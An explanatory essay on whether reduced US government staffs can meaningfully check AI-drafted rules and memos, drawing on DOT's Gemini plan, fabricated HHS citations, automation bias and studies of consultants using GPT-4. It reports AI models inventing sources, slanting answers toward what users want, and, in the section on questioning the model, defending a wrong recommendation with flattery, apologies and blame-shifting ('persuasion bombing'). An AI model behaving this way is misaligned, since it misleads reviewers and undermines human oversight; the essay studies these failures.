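# Whether a reduced government staff can meaningfully review AI-drafted analysis

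## Reviewing an AI-drafted government document

Before an agency head signs a regulation or approves a grant, someone has written a document setting out the problem, the evidence, the cost of each option and what the law allows. Officials increasingly have the first draft written by a large language model, an AI system that generates text in response to a prompt. AI-drafted analysis is a memo, rule, assessment or briefing whose first full text came from a model and then went to staff. The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", a rule or practice that requires a person to check or approve the output before it takes effect.

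US federal agencies are using more AI while their workforce shrinks. The government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses across 56 agencies, more than double the number of uses the year before, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies*. That count includes fraud detection and telephone bots as well as drafting, so it shows how fast agencies are adopting AI but not how many memos the models write. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) describes conflicting goals within the administration, which is cutting staff and closing agencies while pursuing ambitious plans to rescind and write regulations, and is turning to AI to fill the gap.

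### A proposed rule before AI

In a hypothetical but typical case, the Federal Railroad Administration, part of the US Department of Transportation (DOT), wants railways to inspect the brakes of toxic-chemical tank cars more often. An analyst in the safety office reads accident reports, calls inspectors, decides which numbers to trust and writes the first draft. An economist estimates what the extra inspections would cost and how many derailments they might prevent. The analyst catches many mistakes while drafting because the accident reports are open on the desk.

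The draft then goes to a supervisor, often someone with long experience in the field. A good supervisor notices when the analyst has missed an option, when an estimate looks ten times too high, or when a paragraph contradicts what the agency told the industry five years ago.

The railroad agency's lawyers review the draft next, followed by lawyers from the department's general counsel's office. They check that the statute lets the agency do what the draft proposes, that the court cases support the points they are cited for, and that the reasoning would hold up if a railroad sued.

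If the rule is significant enough, the department sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews major regulations before publication. OIRA's staff question the cost and benefit estimates and send the draft to other departments, which may find conflicts with their own rules. The decision-maker, here the railroad administrator or the Secretary of Transportation, usually works from a summary and considers whether the policy is worth defending. After the agency publishes the proposed rule, the public comments on it, the agency responds, and the final rule goes through the same series of reviews.

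A briefing memo takes a shorter route, from the analyst to a supervisor, perhaps a lawyer, and then the decision-maker. It gets no central review or public comment, so an error the supervisor misses will probably reach the decision.

A rule formally gets five or six separate checks, but the later ones depend heavily on the first. The lawyer takes the accident figures as given, the OIRA economist starts from the agency's own cost model, and the Secretary reads a few pages. All of them rely on an analyst having read the evidence, and a model takes over that step when it writes the first draft.

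### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from department records and interviews with six staff members, that DOT planned to write regulations with its version of Google's Gemini model. More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations and staff would do the rest. At a later meeting the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that getting a draft rule out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. The goal was to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for OIRA, in 30 days. Writing and revising a complex rule usually takes months and sometimes years.

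The demonstration was less impressive than the figures. The presenter took a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something that resembled a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the public document that opens a rulemaking. One staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the rule itself, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The presenter was not much worried about "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce in confident prose, because staff would be there to catch them. One employee understood this to mean that their jobs would be "to proofread this machine product".

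If a draft takes 20 minutes and the package is due in 30 days, almost the whole month is left for human work. For one rule with a full team, that might leave a fair amount of time for checking, although the cost estimates and legal clearance have to fit into the same month. Much depends on how many rules the team has to handle at once. ProPublica's account gives no number, but Zerzan told colleagues "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone", which suggests there are many. *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) relays Politico's reporting of a similar problem in Congress, where error-ridden AI-generated bills have overwhelmed the lawyers who draft legislation for the House of Representatives.

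The department also has fewer people to check the work. By January 2026, its staff of 57,000 had shrunk by nearly 4,000, or about 7 percent, since the start of President Trump's second term. Those who left included more than 100 attorneys, whose loss matters more here than the overall percentage because they are the ones who would notice a misread statute. The cuts have also reached people who understand the tools. FedTech cites a warning from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the tax service had lost 63 employees who worked on AI.

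Critics have taken the plan's claims literally. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* argues that the plan goes well beyond supporting officials and leaves decisions to the model. There is some reason to think the plan has been oversold, though. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a federal effort, but two senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica that they doubted this, and one attributed the claim to marketing.

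Only part of what later happened with the plan is known. By January the department had used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule but had not published it. By August it was using AI agents to sort public comments and detect their sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a similar tool that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule. So staff may now get their evidence through a model both when the agency writes a proposed rule and when the public comments on it.

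The department also has a general AI policy, an order dated 26 August 2026 with an effective date still given as "JULY XX, 2026" (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). Its operative sections don't mention Gemini or the 30-day target, but they require "a qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate the results when staff use AI for a final action document. On paper, the department has moved from proofreading to validation. Whether its staff can do this depends on what errors a draft can contain and what it takes to find them.

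### The errors a draft can hold

| Error | What has gone wrong | What a reviewer needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The study, case or report does not exist | The text and a search |
| Wrong figure | A number differs from its source, or measures something else | The source, and sometimes knowledge of the data |
| Misread law | The draft misstates a statute or a case | The statute or case; for claims about the law as a whole, legal expertise |
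| Faulty inference | The source is real but does not support the conclusion | The source, and enough method to judge it |
| Missing consideration | The draft leaves out an option, a cost or an objection | Knowledge of the subject |
| Slanted selection | Each statement is true, but the omitted evidence points the other way | Knowledge of the wider evidence |

Three of the six come from a single set of grant notices. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began to require that its teen pregnancy prevention programs teach "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how a healthy body works. The notices cited seven footnotes in support. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the organisations that sued looked up every one. Two of the articles did not exist. Three more had real authors but the wrong journals, and the real articles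 that HHS might have meant did not support its claims. Judge Christopher Cooper called this pattern "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", which is an inference from the errors and not a finding about how HHS wrote the notices. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that the judge blocked the changes to the grants.

Anyone with access to a journal database, even without training in public health, could have exposed the two invented articles. The faulty inferences are harder to catch. HHS cited one real article, which reported rates of sexually transmitted infection among adults with multiple partners, to support a claim about "adolescent sexual decision-making". To catch that error, a reviewer has to open the study, check whom it covered, and know why that matters.

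The notices also got the law wrong. Congress set aside three quarters of the program's money for replicating approaches "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". HHS made body literacy compulsory for that share of the money too, while conceding in the same notice a "near absence" of standards for teaching it. A reader with the statute at hand could have seen the conflict. Errors in citing court cases can be harder to spot, because a quotation may be nearly right. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that a brief had "at best" misquoted an appeals court on the rule that judges look only at the record the agency had before it. The appeals court's opinion contains similar language, but then describes a class of environmental cases in which courts often look beyond that record.

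Reviewers can easily catch a miscopied figure by checking the source, but it is harder to notice when a draft copies a figure correctly and misstates what it measures. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 94 percent accuracy per issue on benefit claims but, as FedTech notes, only 83 percent per claim. A claim can contain several issues, and an error on any of them makes the whole claim wrong. (With three issues per claim and independent errors, 0.94 cubed gives 0.83.) A briefing that said the department decides 94 percent of claims correctly would therefore be misleading, even though the 94 percent figure is real. The same arithmetic applies to long drafts. If a memo makes 100 factual statements and each is 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 63 percent, again assuming independent errors.

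A reviewer can confirm every citation in a document without noticing that it left out an important consideration. In the early 1980s, for example, DOT's highway safety agency dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because it expected carmakers to install automatic belts that people could detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the decision, in part because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

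Selecting evidence to favor a conclusion also predates AI drafting. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies published a paper on Iraq's weapons programs that left out many of the caveats and dissents in the classified estimate behind it. Only someone who knew the classified estimate could have seen the slant.

Human analysts, then, make all six kinds of error. One difference with a model is the clues a reviewer has for spotting them. Supervisors learn which of their staff are careless with numbers, and a sloppy argument from a person often comes in sloppy prose. A model's prose is fluent throughout, and Ascher points out that how plausible a text sounds is only loosely related to how accurate it is. A model's performance on one task is also a poor guide to its performance on the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI capabilities "jagged"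 because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. The uneven and mostly invisible line between what a system does well and where it fails is sometimes called the competence frontier, and a reviewer cannot tell from the page which side of it a given paragraph came from.

Ascher also worries that AI-drafted analysis will be slanted. Language models tend to produce the answer a user seems to want, so if an official asks for the case for rescinding a rule, the model will produce a presentable one even when the argument is weak.

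Ascher concludes that an agency should not ask a model for work when checking the answer would take as much effort as doing the analysis. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits the holding of one case, but checking that it fits all relevant precedent is close to doing the research again. It is less clear whether agencies should use models to summarise public comments, since thousands of comments may arrive on one proposal and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important one. Ascher suggests testing the model on past rulemakings that staff have already analysed, or comparing its summary with a sample of comments that staff have judged significant. Either test would give an agency some idea of how often the model misses comments, but would not show which ones it missed in a new summary.

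### Meaningful review and rubber-stamping

A review is meaningful when the reviewer could find a serious error and get it corrected. To do this, the reviewer needs time, knowledge of the subject, access to the underlying evidence, and authority to change or stop the document.

In the tank-car example, a veteran brake engineer with an hour to review a 200-page draft has the knowledge but not the time. A bright generalist with two weeks will catch the bad citations but will probably miss the inspection method that fails in cold weather. Even with two weeks, the engineer cannot test the draft's accident figures without the accident data. And if an analyst finds the flaw the night before the package goes to OIRA but has no power to hold it back, the package will go out with the flaw in it.

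Rubber-stamping means approving a document without a check that could have changed the outcome. A reviewer who conscientiously reads every line and corrects the grammar is still rubber-stamping if they could not have found or fixed any error that mattered. To an outsider, this looks the same as a real review because both end in a signature.

The Transportation Department's order partly meets these conditions. "Qualified" covers knowledge, and "responsible" may imply some authority, but the sentence sets no minimum time. The order could also deprive the reviewer of evidence, because the department automatically destroys prompts and outputs after seven days unless they count as official records and someone has moved them to a recordkeeping system. Ascher recommends that whoever reviews a model's output see the prompts, because a leading prompt is one of the few visible signs of a slanted draft.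 In a 30-day process, the prompts behind the first draft could be gone three weeks before the package reaches OIRA.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who has all four may not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on people working with automated aids, including pilots, and described two kinds of mistake that the bias causes. People act on the aid's advice when it is wrong (an error of commission), or they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it (an error of omission). Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as novices.

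A document reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting a false statement because the draft makes it. For example, the reviewer reads that a study supports body literacy, sees a footnote and moves on. Invented sources, wrong figures, misread law and faulty inferences all get through this way. Missing considerations and slanted selection lead instead to errors of omission. If a draft compares three ways to inspect a brake, the reviewer will most likely spend the available hours checking whether it compares them correctly, whereas an analyst who had spent a month on the accident reports might have found a fourth.

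## Four answers to whether a smaller staff can review AI drafts

Some advocates of AI drafting think a small staff can review the drafts because checking one takes little time. A more cautious group thinks a small staff can do it if the agency limits how much the model writes. Critics reply that no amount of checking makes up for skipping the drafting, and some officials in government technology offices would stop checking individual outputs. Nearly all of them have American rulemaking in mind, though much of what they argue also applies to memos and assessments.

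### "Good enough", sooner

Advocates of faster drafting start from how long rules take now. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of the federal limit on fine particles in the air. The revision took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and needed a 200-page preamble (the part of a rule that explains and defends it), all to change one number. The advocates' case runs as follows:

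1. Most of the work in a rule is producing text, and much of that text is routine.
2. Checking a draft takes far less time than writing one.
3. An adequate rule soon is worth more than an excellent rule years later.
4. Officials still make the decisions, so the agency gives up nothing essential.

If all this is right, a smaller staff can review more rules than the old staff could write. The presenter at the Transportation Department's Gemini demonstration called most of what goes into preambles "word salad", according to a staff member who spoke to ProPublica. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit associated with Elon Musk, made a similar pitch in a July 2025 slide deck. Its AI would draft every document for attorneys to edit, while policy and legal teams made all the decisions, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using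 AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025). DOGE proposed to delete half of all federal regulations with 7 percent of the usual human involvement, and allowed 30 minutes of lawyers' time for each proposed and final rule. Bridget Dooling, who reports those figures in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, thinks they are absurd. At 7 percent, a team could handle about 14 times as many rules (1 divided by 0.07).

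The best evidence for quick checking comes from Virginia. Reeve Bull ran the state's Office of Regulatory Management, which began a pilot with a small startup in 2025. The startup's AI compared each regulation with the statute behind it and with other states' rules, and it could estimate costs and benefits. A very rough estimate took about 20 seconds, and a more thorough one, with studies from the web, took 15 to 20 minutes. People then reviewed the output. Bull writes in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* that this was "far faster" than producing the material themselves, but he doesn't say how many hours the review took.

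Virginia's headline results are weak evidence that AI helped. Bull credits the state's wider program with streamlining over 35 percent of regulatory requirements and saving $1.4 billion a year. But by July 2025 the office had already reached 26.8 percent and about $1.2 billion without using AI, according to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Functions Most Amenable to AI-Driven Process Improvement* (2025).

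Bull's better argument is that the alternative to a rough AI analysis is often no analysis. Fewer than 2 percent of federal regulations are "economically significant", the category for which agencies must prepare a detailed cost-benefit analysis, and nobody has to reassess old regulations. Bull would use the AI estimates as a "heat map" to choose which rules officials should study more closely. If the model wrongly flags a rule, an official spends an afternoon discovering the mistake.

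That assumes the official checks the AI's output before acting on it. A DOGE engineer built an AI tool to choose Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation, and it listed some $35,000 contracts as costing $34 million, according to Government Executive's *Artificial intelligence could supercharge Trump’s deregulatory push, but experts flag shortfalls*. Anyone who opened one of those contracts could have seen the mistake.

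Errors in a draft rule do more harm than errors in a heat map, and they worry even Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which likes the DOGE tool. The foundation points out that judges who issued opinions with apparent AI errors could withdraw and correct them. An agency, however, usually has to defend a final rule with the reasoning and record it published, so a court might strike the rule down over a mistake that would have taken minutes to fix.

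It is also unclear who would notice if work considered "good enough" was actually inadequate. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, argues that a company that replaces its workers with AI and lets quality slip will lose sales, but an agency has no sales figures to reveal the same problem.

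### The model as a junior employee

Senior officials have always signed work by people who make mistakes. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, which the Harvard Journal on Legislation published online in April 2026, Jordan Ascher proposes that agencies treat a model as they would a law clerk or a research assistant. Ascher is policy counsel at Governing for Impact, a group that works on regulatory law. The argument has four steps:

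1. Models do some rulemaking tasks well. They can survey a literature, explain competing positions, argue against a proposal and sharpen prose.
2. They also make mistakes, and they lack an employee's judgment, sense of context and professional accountability. Their work therefore needs a manager's full attention, even more than a junior's does.
3. Staff will give it that attention only if the agency designs for it, by protecting their time and adding senior reviewers when the output shapes what a rule requires.
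4. An agency should therefore use models only as fast as its people can check them.

For a shrinking office, the limit on speed matters most. If half the reviewers leave and the rest work no faster, the agency has to halve the amount of AI text it accepts. Ascher expects the next administration to face the same shortage of people and thinks models could help it, but under this limit models do not make up for missing reviewers.

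Ascher wrote in Tech Policy Press, about the Transportation Department's plan, that confirming the reasoning in an AI-written rule could well take as much human oversight and judgment as an ordinary rulemaking. Labor savings have to come from narrower jobs that staff can check easily. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, gives sorting public comments as an example. He told a panel covered by Government Executive that contractors used to photocopy the comments, clip them and sort them into categories, and that software now sorts them quickly and "rather effectively".

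Coglianese thinks the government underuses AI, but he said at a conference in July 2025 that the tools were generally poor at causal judgments, such as whether a regulation is working. Models have improved a great deal since then. Ascher warns that generalisations about their quality become outdated, so an agency has reason to retest its list of suitable tasks as the models change.

Ascher also suggests ways to make a draft easier to check. Staff can tell the model to raise objections before it reaches a conclusion and to mark what is uncertain. They can also ask it the same question several times, because chance affects each answer. If the answers differ, the reviewer knows where to look. Matching answers are less informative, because the model may misread a statute the same way every time.

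Mike Horton, formerly the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer, used a similar comparison to attack the department's plan, telling ProPublica that it was like "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking". Horton and Ascher don't disagree much, because Ascher wouldn't give a junior employee the whole rule either. The comparison is weaker when a supervisor needs to know where a number came from. An analyst can be asked and will remember reading the accident report. A model can also generate an explanation, but the reviewer then has to check it.

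The U.S. Department of Transportation has adopted a little of this in its AI order, under which "the degree of required oversight scales with frequency, persistence, and impact of use". The order does not specify how much oversight a safety rule would get. Ascher concedes that even staff with enough time may rubber-stamp what they receive, and that relying on models for intellectual work may weaken their own ability to analyse.

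### The reasoning happens in the writing

Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write": a view that seemed right falls apart once they try to set it down. Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University who used to work at the White House review office, OIRA, thinks the same thing happens to people who write rules. Several critics have built on this or reached the same answer by other routes. Together their case is:

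1. Officials find out whether a justification holds up by writing it.
2. The law requires the agency to do that reasoning itself.
3. Editing a draft is no substitute, because a busy editor tends to accept the way the draft frames the problem.
4. Properly checking a body of evidence that an AI has assembled, including looking for what is missing, takes longer than having experts assemble it.
5. Many of the experts who could do the checking have left.

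The first three are Dooling's. Elizabeth Skerry of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made the claim about checking time, and Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America made the point about lost experts.

At the July 2025 conference, Dooling said that agencies cannot outsource reasoning and that a human in the loop is "really, really weak sauce" for some tasks, as Government Executive reported. *Ghostwriting the Government* (Dooling, 2025) makes the argument at greater length and also covers legislators who rely on lobbyists for bills and judges who rely on clerks for opinions.

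One objection is that agency heads don't write their own rules now. Dooling answers that a rule is the work of the agency as a whole, so staff may draft it for the agency head. Contractors, lobbyists and AI systems are outsiders, and an agency that signs their work has not done its own reasoning.

The harder cases lie in between. An analyst who argues with a model for two weeks and rewrites most of the preamble has surely done some thinking. Dooling says that if you skip the writing, "it's easy to skip the thinking", which allows that some people won't. Tara Aida, in Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, suggests how that thinking might be lost. Officials who have already made up their minds may still feel some discomfort as they write a defence, and that discomfort can change their view. They may never feel it if a model writes the first draft.

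Evidence about error rates can't settle the separate claim about legal duty. Dooling would say the agency had failed to reason even if a model wrote a flawless preamble. Ascher and a colleague, John Lewis, partly agree with her. In another Notice & Comment post, they argue that the law plausibly requires substantive human involvement, which would rule out handing the entire job to AI.

The critics most directly contradict the advocates of speed on checking time. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, argues that human verifiers would have to confirm every item the AI relied on and also search for important evidence it had missed. She thinks this would "likely take longer" than having experts develop the record in the first place. Neither she nor Bull, who claims the opposite, provides timings.

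They may both be right, because they describe different jobs. When Virginia's AI flags a fee of $200 under a statute that allows $100, an official can settle the matter by reading the statute. Skerry is writing about reviewing the evidence for a new rule, where the reviewer has to look for studies the draft doesn't mention. In the tank-car example, that could mean going back through the accident reports.

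Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. Because agencies already use it, Skerry sets out fallback conditions, including "comprehensive and accurate human verification" of any rule that AI writes. By her estimate of how long verification takes, an agency that complied would lose all the time AI had saved.

Winters told ProPublica that the departure of subject-matter experts made the Transportation Department's plan especially problematic. At the July 2025 conference, a former member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission also described an "exodus," according to Government Executive, but he was mainly talking about people who understand AI. An office could lose either kind of expertise and keep the other. An AI specialist may know nothing about brakes, and a brake engineer who has never used a language model may trust its citations too readily.

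### Stop checking every output

On October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said, as reported by Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He wants AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff. People who think this way reject the question of how a small staff can review every draft:

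1. Agencies no longer have enough people to check each thing an AI system produces.
2. An agency can contain the damage from mistakes by restricting what the system may do.
3. Software can monitor the system continuously and alert staff when something looks wrong.
4. Staff should therefore oversee the system and stop trying to approve each output.

Rojas was talking mainly about IT and security. He would give AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) "minimal privileges, minimal role", and would let them run without a person only where the agency had a good risk framework, had analysed its networks and had a buffer zone to protect those networks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping humans involved, saying that someone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences.

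Justin Ubert, who heads cybersecurity and operations at the Transportation Department's transit agency, made a similar forecast in January 2026. According to ProPublica, he said many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down, and he predicted that humans would eventually only monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

These safeguards suit computer networks better than policy memos. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, and monitoring software can spot a login from the wrong country. A flawed memo causes harm when a decision-maker believes it, and no access setting prevents that. Monitoring software would also have to tell a bad cost estimate from a good one. An agency could still restrict the model by task, for instance by letting it sort comments but not write legal justifications, which would make the idea similar to Ascher's.

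Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, has worked out a version for administrative decisions. An agency would keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, its test results, how the agency monitors it and which version was in use. Judges would ask whether the agency had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". The approach could save labour, because an agency can often reuse one evaluation across many decisions. But Caputo does not offer it as a way to manage with fewer experts, and criticises the government for dismantling its expertise.

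Auditing the drafting system saves time only if the office produces enough documents. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper check takes 40 hours per document, while an audit takes 2,000 hours plus one hour of monitoring per document. For *n* documents, individual checks take 40*n* hours and the audit takes 2,000 + *n*, so the audit takes less time from the 52nd document on. An office that decides thousands of similar benefit claims passes that point quickly, but one that writes a dozen rules a year on unrelated subjects may never reach it, especially if it has to repeat the audit whenever the model changes.

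An audit, like a test of comment summaries, gives only an error rate. If 2 percent of 500 memos contain a serious error, ten of them will mislead someone, and nobody will know which ones. An agency might accept that for routine correspondence, but it would be harder to accept for rules on tank-car brakes.

### Five questions of fact

Part of this dispute is about law, and part is about how much delay a better rule is worth. The rest depends on facts:

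1. **Do professionals notice when AI-drafted analysis is wrong?** Bull and Ascher both rely on reviewers who do. Dooling expects reviewers to accept the draft's framing, especially when they are busy.

2. **Does a human check still add anything?** As models improve, a reviewer may find few errors, or may overrule a draft that was right. Another model might also do the checking better. Ubert's forecast makes sense only if people eventually have little to add.

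3. **How much time does a real check take?** Bull says far less than drafting and Skerry says more. To settle it for a given kind of document, someone would have to time both jobs and count the errors left at the end. The answer may also change as the pile of drafts grows.

4. **Does the skill last?** Today's experienced reviewers learned their subjects largely by doing the research and writing that models now take over. If the skill fades without practice, or new staff never acquire it, an office could review well this year and badly in five years with the same number of people.

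5. **Can reviewers refuse a draft?** DOGE used an AI tool called SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations, according to Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA*. Officials treated its recommendations as presumptively correct, and staff who disagreed had to justify themselves in writing. The housing department has not commented on whether it deployed the tool, as Skerry, in *Trump’s AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, notes. Under a rule like that, a reviewer with a deadline has a reason to let a doubtful recommendation through.

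## Professionals led to wrong conclusions by AI analysis

Bull and Ascher both count on officials to notice when a model's work is wrong. The best-known evidence that officials might miss such errors comes from a study of management consultants. In 2023, researchers from Harvard, MIT, Wharton and Warwick gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and let some of them use GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports the results. It appeared as a working paper that September and in the journal Organization Science in March 2026.

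### The brand case

Every consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

About half of the consultants had to invent a product and plan how to sell it, and AI helped them a great deal. According to the published figures in Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more subtasks, worked about 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 32 percent higher. (The 2023 working paper had put the quality gain above 40 percent.) People who scored in the bottom half at baseline improved by 31 percent, and those in the top half by 11 percent. BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* (2023) reports that around 90 percent of participants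 did better on this task with AI.

The other half had to recommend one of a fictional company's clothing brands for investment, using a spreadsheet of financial data and a set of interview notes. The spreadsheet was misleading without the subtle clues in the interviews about how to read it. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clues, so its analysis pointed to the wrong brand. The researchers chose this case because they wanted a problem that people could solve and GPT-4 would get wrong.

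| Condition | Correct brand | Wrong brand |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60% | 40% |

In a Harvard Business School study, access to GPT-4 nearly doubled consultants' share of wrong answers. The study attributes this to over-reliance, as they tended to trust the model's analysis and follow it to the wrong conclusion. The consultants were experienced, had an incentive to do well, and were doing work that resembled their daily jobs.

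Oddly, the prompting overview seems to have made results worse. Perhaps it led people to use the model more or trust it more, but the experiment can't distinguish between these. The difference may also be due to chance. The two AI groups had 125 and 119 members on this case, so the 10.6 percentage point gap between them has a standard error of about 6 points. It is safer to conclude that a short lesson in prompting did not protect participants. The drop from 84.5 to 70.6 percent is harder to attribute to chance, since it is more than two and a half standard errors if the group without AI was of similar size.

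The table also offers some encouragement about human review, because even in the worst group, 60 percent of consultants chose the right brand while using a model that tended to recommend another. Some may have got a correct answer out of GPT-4 with a lucky prompt, but many must have read the interviews and disagreed with it. Still, enough consultants believed the model to make the group less accurate than it would have been without help.

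### Why the wrong answers read well

The graders on the brand case were experienced BCG consultants and MBA students who had worked in business. They judged whether each recommendation named the right brand and, separately, how coherent it was. They gave consultants with AI higher marks for coherence, even when those consultants had chosen the wrong brand.

The two scores can diverge because a memo can argue coherently for the wrong brand. It can state a recommendation, give three reasons with figures from the spreadsheet, address an objection and propose next steps, and a grader scoring the argument would have no reason to mark it down. GPT-4 was good at producing this structure, whether or not it had interpreted the interviews correctly.

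The graders also had an answer key, which an agency head lacks. In the tank-car example, the Secretary can judge from a few pages whether the argument is coherent, but someone has to go back to the accident reports to check whether the draft's interpretation of the inspection figures is correct. If AI makes the prose better but the conclusion less accurate, the officials furthest from the evidence will think the analysis has improved.

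AI also hides differences between analysts. On the product task, it helped weaker consultants much more than stronger ones. A supervisor who used to read the weaker analysts' memos more closely will therefore find it harder to tell which memos need that attention.

### Questioning the model about its own answer

A reviewer who doubts a paragraph can ask the model to justify it. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original experiment, studied what happened when BCG consultants tried this on the brand case. Walsh summarises the paper in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article for MIT's business school.

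Published accounts give different sample sizes. Walsh refers to 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants. The figures probably count different groups. The two AI groups on the brand case total exactly 244, and the 72 are the consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output. The 4,339 prompts fit the larger group better, at about 18 per person rather than 60.

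If that reading is right, only about 30 percent of the consultants with AI challenged its analysis in the chat. The rest may have checked the analysis against the spreadsheet without mentioning it in the chat, so the figure does not measure how many were careless. But it does suggest that most people did not argue with a confident analysis.

Those who did argue got more argument back. According to Walsh, GPT-4's replies changed in three stages:

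1. At first they contained more statistics and more supporting detail for the original recommendation.
2. If the consultant pressed further, they included apologies, compliments and assurances about the effort that had gone into the analysis, with the same recommendation at the end.
3. After more questions, they drew on a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

Some replies apologised for an error and called it minor. Others shifted the blame, for instance by saying that the consultant had not provided any financial data. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

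A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, which already contains its first analysis. Asking "are you sure?" adds no new evidence about the brands, so the reply may be a longer defence of the same conclusion.

A model that tends to agree with its user might abandon a correct paragraph because a reviewer sounded doubtful. The reviewer then learns little about whether the paragraph is true, since the reply depends on how the conversation went as much as on the evidence. It would be more useful to ask which interview, page or spreadsheet row supports the paragraph, because the reviewer can check that source outside the chat.

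The researchers make similar recommendations. They want staff to check facts outside the chat window and ask the model for neutral answers instead of confident narratives. They also want organisations to run separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output, though how well this works depends on how good those systems are.

Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, objects that the study's model, GPT-4, dates from 2023, and doubts that the brand case has a correct answer. A business student might reasonably defend a different choice against a professor, and nobody would call it persuasion bombing. The doubt about a correct answer is the weaker objection, because 84.5 percent of the consultants without AI chose the brand that the researchers counted as correct. This isn't proof, since consultants at one firm may share habits of thought, but it suggests that the evidence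 favored that brand. The model's age is a more serious problem, because how a model responds to a challenge depends on its training, and developers have changed their training many times since 2023.

The researchers' conclusion also goes further than the chat logs, which show what GPT-4 generated when consultants pushed back but not whether it changed their minds. To test that, one would want to compare how often the 72 chose the right brand with how often similar consultants did when they had the same doubts but checked them elsewhere. Walsh quotes Randazzo's view that people are persuaded, or "simply beaten down enough", but gives no such comparison. So the study is good evidence that questioning GPT-4 was a poor way to check it, but weaker evidence that questioning it was worse than doing nothing.

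### An experiment at a central bank

*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the Central Bank of Ireland, which supervises the country's financial firms. This setting is closer to government work than consulting for a clothing brand. The trial involved 143 staff, about 7 percent of the total. Each chose either a document task or a data task and completed a first round without AI. The researchers then gave a randomly selected group access to a tool built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

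| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Document task, quality (0 to 4) | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Document task, average time | 50 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Data task, score (out of 40) | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Data task, average time | 32.5 minutes | 33.5 minutes |

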